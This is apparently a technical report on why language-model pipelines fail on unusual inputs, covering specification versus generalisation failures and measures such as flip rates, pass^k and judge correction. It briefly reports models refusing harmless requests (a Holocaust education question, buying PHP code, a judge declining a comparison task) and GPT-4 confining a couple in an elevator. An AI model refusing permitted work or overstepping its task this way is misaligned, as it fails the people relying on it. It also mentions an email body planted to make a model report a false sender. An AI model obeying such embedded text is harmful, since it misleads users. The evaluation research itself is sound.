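# Why language-model pipelines fail on unusual inputs even when the prompt is clear

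## What it means for a clear prompt to fail on an unusual input

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text and that produces new text in response to the text it receives. A prompt is the instruction someone writes for it. Most people know these models as chatbots, but organisations also use them to apply one unchanged prompt to thousands of documents, to extract facts from them, sort them or summarise them. Shankar and Husain (2026), in *Evals for AI Engineers*, count information extraction among the critical uses, along with customer service, content creation and decision support. In this report, a "pipeline" is a program that passes each of many inputs through one or more language-model calls with fixed prompts.

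*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (Shankar, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline for analyzing student course reviews. One step pastes each review into a prompt that tells the model to extract complaints and supporting quotes. Another merges complaints that mean the same thing ("professor talks too fast", "professor speaks quickly"), and the last writes a summary of each complaint. The developer writes each instruction once, with a slot for the document and a list of fields to return, so an unusual review gets the same prompt as any other.

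Gupta and Husain (2025), in *AI Evals*, give a simpler example of an email product that extracts the sender's name, summarises the key requests and assigns a category. An email arrives that mentions Elon Musk or Donald Trump in its body, and the model returns that name as the sender. The example is hypothetical, but similar failures occur in released models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) documents a GPT model that refused a legitimate educational question involving the Holocaust, and a Claude Sonnet model that refused a harmless question about buying PHP code, citing its financial vocabulary. In both cases, a surface feature of the input seems to have triggered behaviour that belonged to other inputs. These chat queries were chosen because they went wrong, so they don't show how often a pipeline would fail this way.

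### Three gaps

Shankar, Chopra and colleagues offer a scheme for locating such failures. They built DocWrangler, an editor for writing and debugging pipelines, and tested it with users. Their scheme borrows the design theorist Donald Norman's idea of a "gulf" between a person and a machine. It has three elements, the developer, the pipeline and the data, with a gulf between each pair.

The gap of comprehension is the developer's incomplete knowledge of the data. Thousands of emails may arrive in a day and nobody reads them all, so the developer may not know that some are forwarded newsletters about politicians. Errors in the outputs are also easy to miss, since a few misidentified senders are hard to spot among thousands of correct ones.

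The gap of specification lies between the developer and the pipeline. Developers have to work out what they want and then get it into a prompt. Gupta and Husain's prompt runs "Extract the sender's name and summarize the key requests in this email", which sounds specific until one asks whether the sender is the display name, the address or both, or whether the summary should include requests that the writer only implies. Developers often can't answer such questions in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners evaluate model outputs and found that grading changed the standards: people refined their criteria as they went, and even returned to change earlier grades. They call this criteria drift. (Gupta and Husain credit the three-gap scheme to this 2024 paper, but it is in the DocWrangler paper that Shankar and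 a partly different set of co-authors lay it out.)

The gap of generalisation lies between the pipeline and the data, and the Musk email is an example of it. According to Shankar, Chopra and colleagues, the gap persists even when the pipeline captures the developer's intent perfectly. They say it typically appears with long documents and with operations that require reasoning about several elements at once. Gupta and Husain add that the gap will always exist to some degree, because no model will be accurate on all inputs. That is true but not very informative, because it also applies to human clerks and would hold whether the error rate were one in ten or one in a million.

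Strick van Linschoten (2025) remarks in *How to think about evals*, notes from a course that Husain and Shankar teach, that specification and generalisation problems can feel alike. The distinction matters because a specification problem calls for a more specific prompt, while a generalisation problem may call for splitting up the task.

It is tempting to sort prompts into clear ones and unclear ones, but the email prompt is both. It leaves open whether "sender" means a display name or an address. It leaves nothing open about whether a politician whom the writer happens to mention sent the email. Clarity therefore has to be judged one requirement and one input at a time, where a requirement is one checkable condition that an output should meet, whether or not the prompt states it. Some definitions follow from this:

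- Underspecification is the omission of an essential requirement from a prompt, so that several inconsistent behaviours would all comply with it. Researchers study it with experiments that change the instructions.
- A specification failure is a bad output that arises because the prompt did not settle what the developer wanted for that input.
- A generalisation failure is a bad output on an input for which the prompt did settle it.

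Some apparent failures are neither, because the output was fine and the answer key or the grader was wrong.

### Unusual compared with what?

An input can be unusual because it is rare in the model's training data, because it is unlike the test cases on which the developer tried the prompt, or because it is unlike the worked examples that many prompts include to show what a good output looks like. An input can be unusual in one of these senses but not in another. Text about Elon Musk is surely plentiful in any large collection of web pages, and the familiarity of the name could even be part of the trouble. The email is unusual because the developer tried the prompt on a dozen messages about invoices and meeting times. An email in a seldom-written dialect might be rare in the training data but similar to many of the developer's test cases. From here on, an unusual input means one unlike those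 the developer tested, whatever its frequency in training.

Researchers often prefer the term "out-of-distribution", which means nothing until someone names the reference set. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems, treats a shift as a relation between two datasets. Let x be an input and y its correct output, so that

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

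Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, new kinds of email arrive, but the rule that links an email to its sender still holds. Under label shift, p(y | x) changes. The review's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

This matches the two kinds of failure fairly well. If a prompt asks for the sentiment of "it doesn't run" without indicating the product, p(y | x) is not settled, and the model has no right answer to generalise to. The review makes much the same point about examples with contradictory labels. One remedy it notes is adding an indicator of the domain to the input, which turns the label shift into a covariate shift. Writing a missing requirement into a prompt has the same effect.

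Most people who call an input unusual probably mean that it is rare in the training data, which is the hardest comparison to check. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin assessed these summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers mention well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but omit the version, and none lists the specific websites it crawled. Readers therefore can't tell which documents a model saw, or how many were emails that mention a celebrity. The lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, grades the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Public access to a model's weights doesn't help much either. Stanford CRFM's *The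 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators, gave DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26 although both release model weights, and found training data opaque across the industry.

The 2022 review uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation without verifying that the test data differ from the training data, often because the researchers cannot access the training data.

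The fully open OLMo models are one exception. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches their entire training set (3.2 billion documents for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct) for text that matches spans of a model's output. But searching for matching wording is a poor way to count documents of a given kind, such as emails whose sender is not the most famous person named. Another exception is a small model that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained from scratch in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026). Its training data was simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, so any typo they then inserted was out-of-distribution. They lost that guarantee when they moved on to Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on vastly more text, because web text is full of typos.

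A developer can check the other two comparisons in an afternoon, because the test cases and the prompt's examples are already on file.

### A working criterion

We propose the following test, which is not an established one, for whether a particular bad output came from a failure of specification or of generalisation. Several competent readers each receive the prompt and the input, but not the model's output, and separately give what they think is the right output. If they agree and the model's output differs from their answer, generalisation failed, but if they disagree, the specification failed.

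For the Musk email, everyone names the person in the "From" line. But if an assistant writes on a director's behalf, from the assistant's own account, and signs with the director's name, some readers will name the assistant and others the director. In that case the prompt is at fault, whichever name the model returns.

The readers may also agree with the model while the developer still marks the output wrong. The developer should then recheck the answer key. If the developer withdraws the mark, the measurement was wrong. If they stand by it, the prompt conveyed something other than what they wanted, which is also a specification failure. Criteria drift makes this case more common than it sounds.

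The closest precedent is a study of rules for AI systems, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025). It describes an exchange in which GPT-4 was asked to operate an elevator under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. When told of a lockdown during an epidemic, GPT-4 shut a couple inside to keep them safe. The rule against allowing harm through inaction permits that reading and many others. To measure such ambiguity, the researchers gave a panel of "reasonable interpreters" 5,000 scenarios drawn from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, and recorded how much the panel disagreed about whether a response complied with a rule. Rewriting the ambiguous rules made the panel significantly more consistent. Since the scenarios stayed the same and only the rules changed, this is decent evidence that disagreement depends at least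 partly on wording.

"Agree" needs a sharper meaning, and Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, supply one. They ask each rater whether a rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case, and combine the answers into a judgment of 0, ½ or 1. With x̄ as the average across raters, disagreement on the case is

d = 4 · x̄ · (1 − x̄),

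which is 0 under full consensus and 1 at an even split. If nine of ten readers firmly accept an output and one firmly rejects it, d is 0.36; at seven to three it is already 0.84. The score also reaches 1 when every rater answers ½, that is, when nobody can tell what the rule implies. Readers who share the same uncertainty have not agreed in the sense that matters here, so the criterion should require confident answers as well as matching ones. Dong and colleagues stress that their scores have meaning only relative to the chosen cases and raters. The same goes for the criterion. Two accountants may agree on what "net amount" means where two novelists would not, and no formula says where to set the cut-off.

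Readers can also disagree for reasons other than the prompt, such as carelessness or fatigue by page 80 of a contract. Husain and Shankar's guide *AI Evals* describes a sensible procedure for human graders. They label the same examples independently, then meet to work out which part of the instructions caused each disagreement and what rule would settle it. If a reader says "I missed that line", the prompt did not cause the disagreement.

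Using language models as the readers would be cheaper, and He et al. did so with a panel of LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether another model's output meets a criterion. Disagreement among models seems informative. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. Agreement among the three was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the paper traces most of the disputes to different readings of the specification rather than to oversight.

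Agreement among models is much less reliable. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) calls it weak evidence of correctness because models share training data and defaults. The models on a panel might well all return "Elon Musk", and a developer who trusted them would conclude that nothing had gone wrong. Models can help find unclear prompts, but people need to judge whether generalisation failed.

### The redescription objection

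The main objection is that any prompt can be called unclear after it fails. Once the Musk email has failed, anyone can say that the prompt lacked the sentence "ignore names in the body". Some such sentence exists for every failure, so on this view there are no generalisation failures, only incomplete prompts. The objection has support in law, from which He and colleagues cite the maxim that "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation".

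One reply is that the readers already understood what the developer wanted without the extra sentence. A stronger reply is that the missing-rule explanation can be tested. If a missing rule caused the failure, adding it should prevent the failure on new inputs of the same kind, such as emails that mention other public figures, quote a celebrity in an earlier reply, or forward a news article. The developer can collect such emails in advance and score them as a slice, a defined subset of inputs that gets its own score. If the rule fixes the Musk email but the model still returns a football manager as the sender of the next one, the missing rule was not the only cause.

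The rule must also not cause errors on other inputs. "Ignore names in the body" fails on mail from a shared address such as a helpdesk, where the writer's name appears only in the signature. So the developer adds an exception for signatures, then another for signatures inside quoted replies, and the prompt gradually becomes a list of fixes for past complaints. Husain and Shankar describe the same problem for developers who tune the prompt of an automated grader. Each revision is shaped by the examples that led to it, so scores on those examples can rise while performance on new ones stays poor. They recommend keeping a set of labelled examples untouched until the end.

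Sometimes the added rule works across the whole slice and harms nothing. The objection then has some merit, and a developer with a deadline should add the rule even though it is redundant. By the definitions above, the original error is still a generalisation failure, because a competent reader already had all the information needed.

### Random variation and deliberate attacks

A model can also get the sender wrong by chance. Model outputs are probabilistic, and Gupta and Husain point out that the same prompt can yield different results. One bad output might be a one-in-fifty error that could have happened on any email. Running the same prompt and email many times tests for this. The results give a flip rate, the share of inputs whose output or correctness changes between two conditions, which here are two runs with nothing altered. Evidence that emails about public figures cause trouble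 would be an error rate, over repeated runs, that clearly exceeds the rate on ordinary emails.

Someone can also attack the email product by writing an email body that instructs the model to report a false sender. Suresh and colleagues count jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, as out-of-distribution inputs alongside typos. That grouping may suit a study of what happens inside a model, but for a pipeline it is better to treat attacks separately, because an attack's success rate depends on how hard the attacker tries, whereas the Musk email comes from a correspondent who meant no harm and did not know that a model would process it.

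## How the failures are measured

To find out how often the email product misidentifies senders, and on which emails, the developer collects test emails, writes down the right answer for each and compares. Let cᵢ be 1 if the output for input i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy on a slice s of n inputs is

Acc(s) = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ, summed over the inputs in s.

If every input belongs to exactly one slice, overall accuracy is the sum of w(s) · Acc(s) over all slices, where w(s) is the share of inputs in slice s and Acc(s) is the accuracy on that slice. Worst-slice accuracy is the smallest Acc(s).

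### Small slices and small test sets

Suppose that 95% of emails are ordinary and the pipeline gets 98% of them right, while 5% are unusual and it gets 60% of those right. Overall accuracy is

0.95 · 0.98 + 0.05 · 0.60 = 0.961.

The pipeline's overall accuracy is 96.1%, which would satisfy most developers, but the unusual emails cause slightly more than half of its errors. If it got every unusual email wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 93.1%.

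A small test set may miss the problem altogether. To find it, the developer needs to see an unusual email that fails, and only 2% of all emails are unusual and fail. A random sample of 50 emails has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of these, compared with a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of including no unusual emails at all.

Measuring the 60% takes many more. The usual formula for estimating a proportion p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

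n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / m².

With p = 0.6 and m = 0.1, n is about 92 unusual emails. If one email in twenty is unusual, the developer would have to draw and label about 1,840 emails at random to get that many. It takes much less work to search for unusual emails, score them as a slice and weight the result by the slice's true share. But this only works for kinds of email that the developer has already thought of.

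Worst-slice accuracy has the opposite weakness of raising false alarms. Suppose the true accuracy is 96% everywhere and a developer scores twenty slices of twenty emails each. There is a 59% chance that at least one slice will score 85% or lower by chance. A slice that looks bad in a first search therefore needs a second sample before anyone tries to explain it.

### Two prompts with the same score

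Accuracy can also stay the same while the outputs change a great deal. Say prompts A and B each get 90 of 100 emails right, but they fail on different emails. Then 80 emails are right under both prompts, 10 only under A and 10 only under B. The flip rate catches this. With cᵢ and cᵢ′ as the correctness of input i under the two conditions,

flip rate = the share of inputs for which cᵢ ≠ cᵢ′,

which here is 20%. If g is the share of inputs that go from wrong to right and l the share that go from right to wrong, accuracy changes by g − l, while the flip rate is g + l. Gains and losses cancel in the first and add up in the second.

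Several common measures share accuracy's blind spot. One is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt versions. If A₁, …, Aₘ are the accuracies under m versions and Ā is their mean,

SD = √[(1/m) · Σ (Aⱼ − Ā)²],

which is zero for prompts A and B. Another comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who define prompt robustness as accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Prompts A and B would get a perfect 1. Even the McNemar test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies to changes on individual tasks, only asks whether g and l differ by more than chance. With ten gains against ten losses it finds nothing. That is the right answer to the question of which prompt is better, but it doesn't reveal whether a given customer's email will get the same treatment after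 an update.

The 20% figure includes only changes in correctness. If a pipeline that sorts emails switches an email from one wrong category to another, that is an output flip but not a correctness flip. Papers don't always make clear which they count, and the two rates can differ a lot on a subset with many errors. Both rates also miss changes in the model's probabilities that leave its answer the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85. It recommends comparing the probabilities directly, but that is impossible with models such as Claude whose providers don't reveal them.

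### Scores that require every attempt to succeed

Some measures give credit only for repeated success. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the average over tasks. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five gets a pass^3 of 4/10, because only four of the ten possible sets of three runs avoid the failure. The similarly named pass@k is far more lenient, since it requires just one success in k attempts. It suits programming, where a developer can run tests and keep the version that works. A pipeline that processes each email once has no such second chance.

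In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) vary the prompt instead of repeating it. They test models on groups of "cousin prompts", which express similar intents with small differences in wording, added constraints or numbers. For example, one prompt asks for a blog post about sleep of "at least 400 words", and a cousin asks for "around 450 words". A group of k cousin prompts scores 1 if the model succeeds on all of them and 0 otherwise, and their metric, reliable@k, is the average score over groups.

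Reliable@10 scores can be far below a model's accuracy because they require all ten answers to be right. If a model is right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, its reliable@10 is 0.96¹⁰, or 66%. A drop from 96% to 66% is therefore not enough to show that the model is sensitive to wording.

Real errors are rarely independent, so the size of the drop from accuracy to pass^k is informative. For a given average accuracy, pass^k is lowest when every input has the same chance of success, and highest when some inputs always succeed and the rest always fail, in which case it equals accuracy. At 96% accuracy, pass^10 can therefore be anywhere from 66% to 96%. In the email example, if each ordinary email has a 98% chance of success and each unusual one a 60% chance, pass^10 is about 78%, and the unusual emails contribute almost nothing to it.

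*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents twenty times on each of 507 business tasks and found large differences in consistency between models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single runs, and its pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all twenty runs, was 46.9%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so it solves some tasks nearly every time and seldom solves the others. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of tasks at least once in twenty attempts, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. *SEATauBench* (2026) separates consistency from accuracy by dividing pass^k by the single-run success rate. That ratio would be 0.80 for GPT-6 Astra and about 0.25 for the older GPT-5.2.

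The choice of estimator also affects the reported score. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all twenty runs on 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%), but its reported pass^20 is 11.75%. The reported figure is higher because the paper uses a "plug-in" estimator, which raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power and so gives partial credit to a task that succeeded in nineteen runs.

An input that fails in every run is the most useful finding for a developer, because bad luck becomes an unlikely explanation. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, has 18 tasks of a type labelled "divert". Eleven of thirteen agents got none of these tasks right three times in a row, and the best agent did so on only two tasks. Repeating the run can't show why an input fails. The agents may generalise badly, the instructions may leave the right decision open, or the answer key may be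 wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher for all agents on those tasks.

### The unchanged prompt as a baseline

A flip rate between two prompts means little until one knows the flip rate of a single prompt against itself. If an input has a chance p of success on each run, two runs of the same prompt will disagree about it with probability

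2 · p · (1 − p).

If a model choosing between two labels gives an email one of them with probability p, two independent runs of the same prompt will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is about 4% at p = 0.98 and 48% at p = 0.6. Nearly half the labels in a slice of difficult emails could therefore change between runs with the same prompt, and a developer who had just reworded the prompt might well blame the rewording. The baseline rate has to be measured on that same slice, since measuring it on ordinary emails would give a rate about twelve times too low.

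Developers sometimes hope to avoid this by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero. It doesn't fully work. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and outcomes still varied from run to run. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers can both change an output. They measure consistency as the average over tasks of

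(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The score is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. It remained low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Their tasks involve long chains of actions in which small differences can accumulate, so a pipeline that makes one short call per email should be steadier.

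*ReJump* (2025) divides the standard deviation across prompt versions by the standard deviation across repeated runs of one prompt. A ratio near 1 means that rewording adds no variation beyond that of repeated runs, but each standard deviation is computed from only three values, so the ratio is imprecise. Dong, Zhang and colleagues compare reliable@10, which varies the prompt, with pass^10, which repeats it. Llama-3.3-70B scored 92.1% accuracy on the original prompts, 85.6% on pass^10 and 71.0% on reliable@10. Repetition alone therefore accounts for 6.5 points of the 21.1-point drop. The other 14.6 points come from the changes to the prompts, although some of those changes also make the task harder.

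Testing whether a particular edit changed a model's answer requires a comparison with irrelevant edits as well as with repeated runs. If an experimenter changes a patient's gender in a medical question, for example, the answer might change only because the wording did. When Yang and colleagues swapped gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9%. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. In another dataset, they tested 24 combinations of edit, task and model. Fourteen showed more change than repeated runs of the unedited prompt, but only two of those also showed more change than paraphrasing. The paraphrase must alter about as much text as the edit does, because on one task the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the text grew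 from 5% to 60%.

Repeated runs also make comparisons more precise, within limits. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data variance comes from the choice of questions, since another sample would have been easier or harder, while prediction variance comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction variance. If the unusual emails score 60% because each one succeeds six times in ten, ten runs on each of nine or ten emails would be about as informative as one run on each of 92. If they score 60% because six in ten emails always succeed and the rest always fail, repeated runs add no information and the developer needs more emails.

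Testing both candidates on the same questions also helps, since neither can benefit from an easier set. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 11 percentage points when each model answers once and their results are analyzed separately. Wang puts it at 2 to 4 points when the questions are paired and the runs are averaged. The same statistics apply when comparing two prompts.

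### StabilityBench, a test without that baseline

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, show what goes wrong when the baseline is missing. Their program places questions from existing benchmarks in longer conversations that should not change the right answers. One module simulates a user with a given first language, education, manner of speaking and, in some cases, insurance status. Another adds "baits", such as a false hint ("Note: the area is 0"), a wrong answer proposed by the user, the question "Are you sure?" or distracting background. They tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families on competition mathematics, school mathematics, health questions and harmful requests that a model should refuse.

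They report a flip rate, defined as above, and a degradation rate:

degradation rate = P(wrong after the change | right before it).

Baits produced degradation rates above 15% in every model family. On health questions, distracting context caused the most degradation, at 27.2%, and simulated users produced rates above 17%. On harmful requests, the rates for simulated users ranged from 2.5% to 12.5%. The paper concludes that the models are unstable in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

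The paper gives no flip or degradation rate for asking the original questions twice, although the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, where answers vary. The degradation rate counts only losses, because it starts from the questions that the model got right the first time, some of them by luck. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, asking the same questions again yields a degradation rate of 10% and a flip rate of 18%. The paper's results are averages over five random seeds, which makes these rates more stable but doesn't remove the part due to chance. So the 2.5% to 12.5% on harmful requests could be mostly noise. The 27.2% is harder to attribute to chance, because chance affects every bait equally for any one model, and some baits did far less harm than others. Sample size is also a problem, since the competition mathematics set has only 15 problems, each worth 6.7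 percentage points.

Kondrup and colleagues checked whether their changes preserved the task by asking GPT-4o-mini to compare each altered question with the original. It approved 93% to 100% in three of the benchmarks but only 35% of the harmful requests. After inspecting the results, the researchers attributed part of the low figure to the judge, which had refused to engage with the harmful text even though it only had to compare two versions. The 35% is therefore a poor measure of whether the altered requests preserved the task, since it partly reflects the judge's own failure on inputs that were unusual for it.

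### When the scoring is at fault

The correctness label cᵢ, which we have taken for granted so far, can be unreliable when a question is reworded but its answer key stays the same. For *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) had models write nine rewordings of each of 11,469 trivia questions, then checked the answers against the original key. One question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the answer is Khartoum. A rewording asks at which "geographical location" they meet. The model answered "Sudan's confluence", which the paper presents as sensitivity to slight changes in wording. But the original key no longer fits, because the new question doesn't ask for a city, and the model's answer is clumsy but not obviously wrong.

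In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The templates vary the instructions, the labels on the answer options (letters or numbers) and the requested reply format. They scored the responses both with the rigid methods common in earlier work and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

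The rigid method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the most probable one as its answer, without using a written reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under this method ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Guessing among the four options would score 0.25. With the judge, the mean accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. The model could evidently answer most of the questions correctly under all the templates, but the rigid method failed to detect this under some of them.

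The models' rankings also became more consistent. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical order. Among the four open models on ARC-Challenge, average agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Older models showed the same pattern. The standard deviation for Llama-2 fell from 0.141 to 0.018, so recent training can't be the whole explanation.

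Carefully written rules can work as well as judges. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the rigid method counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". On the mathematics benchmark, the rules use algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and the rankings agreed at 0.96 with either method. Code may therefore be adequate for checking dates or amounts in a pipeline, provided it treats "3 May" and "May 3rd" as the same day.

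The paper's human check complicates its conclusion. For each benchmark, three students graded 600 answers, which were one model's replies to 50 questions under each of twelve prompt templates. Across the six benchmarks, only 73% of questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. The figure was 88% for short factual questions, 86% for ARC-Challenge and just 52% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues call these rates "notably high", but they also mean that for more than a quarter of the questions, at least one rewording that should not matter changed whether the answer was correct.

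Testing twelve templates gives each question many chances to get a different answer, so this overstates the effect of a single rewording. Two randomly chosen templates would disagree on roughly 4.5% to 9% of questions. The minimum assumes that only one template gives a different answer on each unstable question, and the maximum follows from the reported agreement across templates (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81). Accuracy still barely moves, because gains and losses largely cancel. The study makes a strong case that the huge swings in older benchmark scores were measurement faults, but it doesn't show that individual outputs are stable. It also gives no figure for repeated runs of one template, so some of the remaining flips could be ordinary run-to-run variation, even though the models always chose the most likely next word.

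### Checking the judge

An LLM judge replaces one measurement problem with another. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge will on average report

p̂ = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ from outputs that people have labelled, and then correcting the score. Solving for θ gives

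θ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The paper illustrates the bias with a judge that has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. Applied to the email example, that judge would report 88.8% for ordinary emails and 66% for unusual ones, which shrinks a gap of 38 points to 23. The correction restores the true figures only if the judge is equally good on both slices. Suppose it is more lenient with unusual emails and rejects just 40% of the wrong outputs there:

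| Slice | True accuracy | Judge's score | After correction with q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emails | 98% | 88.8% | 98% |
| Unusual emails, same judge quality | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| Unusual emails, lenient judge | 60% | 78% | 80% |

In the last row, the correction makes matters worse. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that scores become biased or unstable when a judge's quality varies across the test set, and it includes a version of its method that allows error rates to differ between strata.

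There are good reasons to expect judges to be uneven. A judge may make the same mistake as the pipeline, as with the Musk email. The judge in the study by Hua and colleagues had the correct answer to compare against, which a pipeline in daily use lacks for new emails. Judges also have known biases. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) lists preferences based on an answer's position, its length and whether the judge's own model wrote it, and treats outputs from newer models as a shift away from the judge's training data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses to deliberate attacks, some of them garbled, and found that good results on standard examples did not carry over. One judge's accuracy fell as low as 45% on outputs from a Llama model, when chance would give about 50%. Attacks are an extreme case, and an odd but honest email should be easier to judge.

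The usual way to check a judge is to have people label a sample of outputs and count how often the judge agrees with them. *D3-Gym* (2026) reports a small but careful check, in which a researcher labelled 52 outputs and the judge agreed on 48. The judge rejected four correct outputs and apparently accepted no bad ones. But the reported rates imply that only about 21 of the outputs were bad, and a judge that accepts 13% of bad outputs could still make no mistakes on 21. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a judge that agreed with people about 76% of the time as reliable. That may be good enough to rank models that lie far apart, but not to measure a pipeline that is wrong 4% of the time, because the judge's errors would far outnumber the pipeline's.

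Human graders disagree with one another, and their criteria also shift as they grade. On NarrativeQA, the benchmark with the loosest answers, Hua and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the student graders at a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.98 on ARC-Challenge. The students agreed with one another at only 0.69 on the same stories, so the judge could hardly have done better.

Which outputs people label matters as much as how many they label. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) drew 250 responses evenly from five score bands, so that poor answers got as much attention as good ones, and traced most of the disagreements to judges that matched keywords superficially or were too lenient. A developer worried about unusual emails would do better to sample by kind of email. The 92 unusual emails from earlier would contain about 37 wrong outputs, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.7 to within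 about 15 percentage points. Because people have labelled that whole sample, the developer already knows the accuracy on unusual emails without a judge. The judge is useful for later emails, as long as they resemble the ones on which people checked it.

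## Experiments that change the instructions

If an unclear prompt causes a failure, a clearer prompt should remove it. Researchers test this by holding the task and the inputs fixed, varying what the prompt says, and seeing how much of the failure moves with it. For a requirement r, let S₁(r) be the share of outputs that meet r when the prompt states it, and S₀(r) the share that meet it when the prompt leaves it out. Then

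S₁(r) − S₀(r)

is the cost of leaving r out, and 1 − S₁(r) is what still goes wrong after the model has been told. As a first approximation, the difference measures specification failures and the remainder measures generalisation failures.

### Leaving requirements out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, ran this experiment on 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. (This is a different group from the one that swapped genders in medical questions.) About a third of the requirements came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o proposed the rest, partly by brainstorming and partly by looking for mistakes in the outputs of smaller models. The researchers then kept the requirements that at least one of three people marked as important.

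Each prompt contained a one-line task description and ten of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in exactly half the prompts. This kept the prompts about equally long, so the effect of a requirement wouldn't be confused with that of a longer prompt. They ran GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on 100 test inputs per task and checked the outputs with short programs or an LLM judge. A human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of 1,095 sampled verdicts.

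Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of outputs. This rate was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%. It was 65.2% for requirements taken from developers' own prompts, so developers had written many instructions that the models would have followed anyway.

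The results for conditional requirements, which apply only to some inputs, are the most relevant to unusual inputs. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas only if the trip crosses a border. The models met 22.9% of these requirements when the prompt omitted them, compared with 53.2% of requirements that apply to every input. Developers also seldom write conditional requirements down. They made up 40% of the full list but only 14.3% of the requirements from published prompts.

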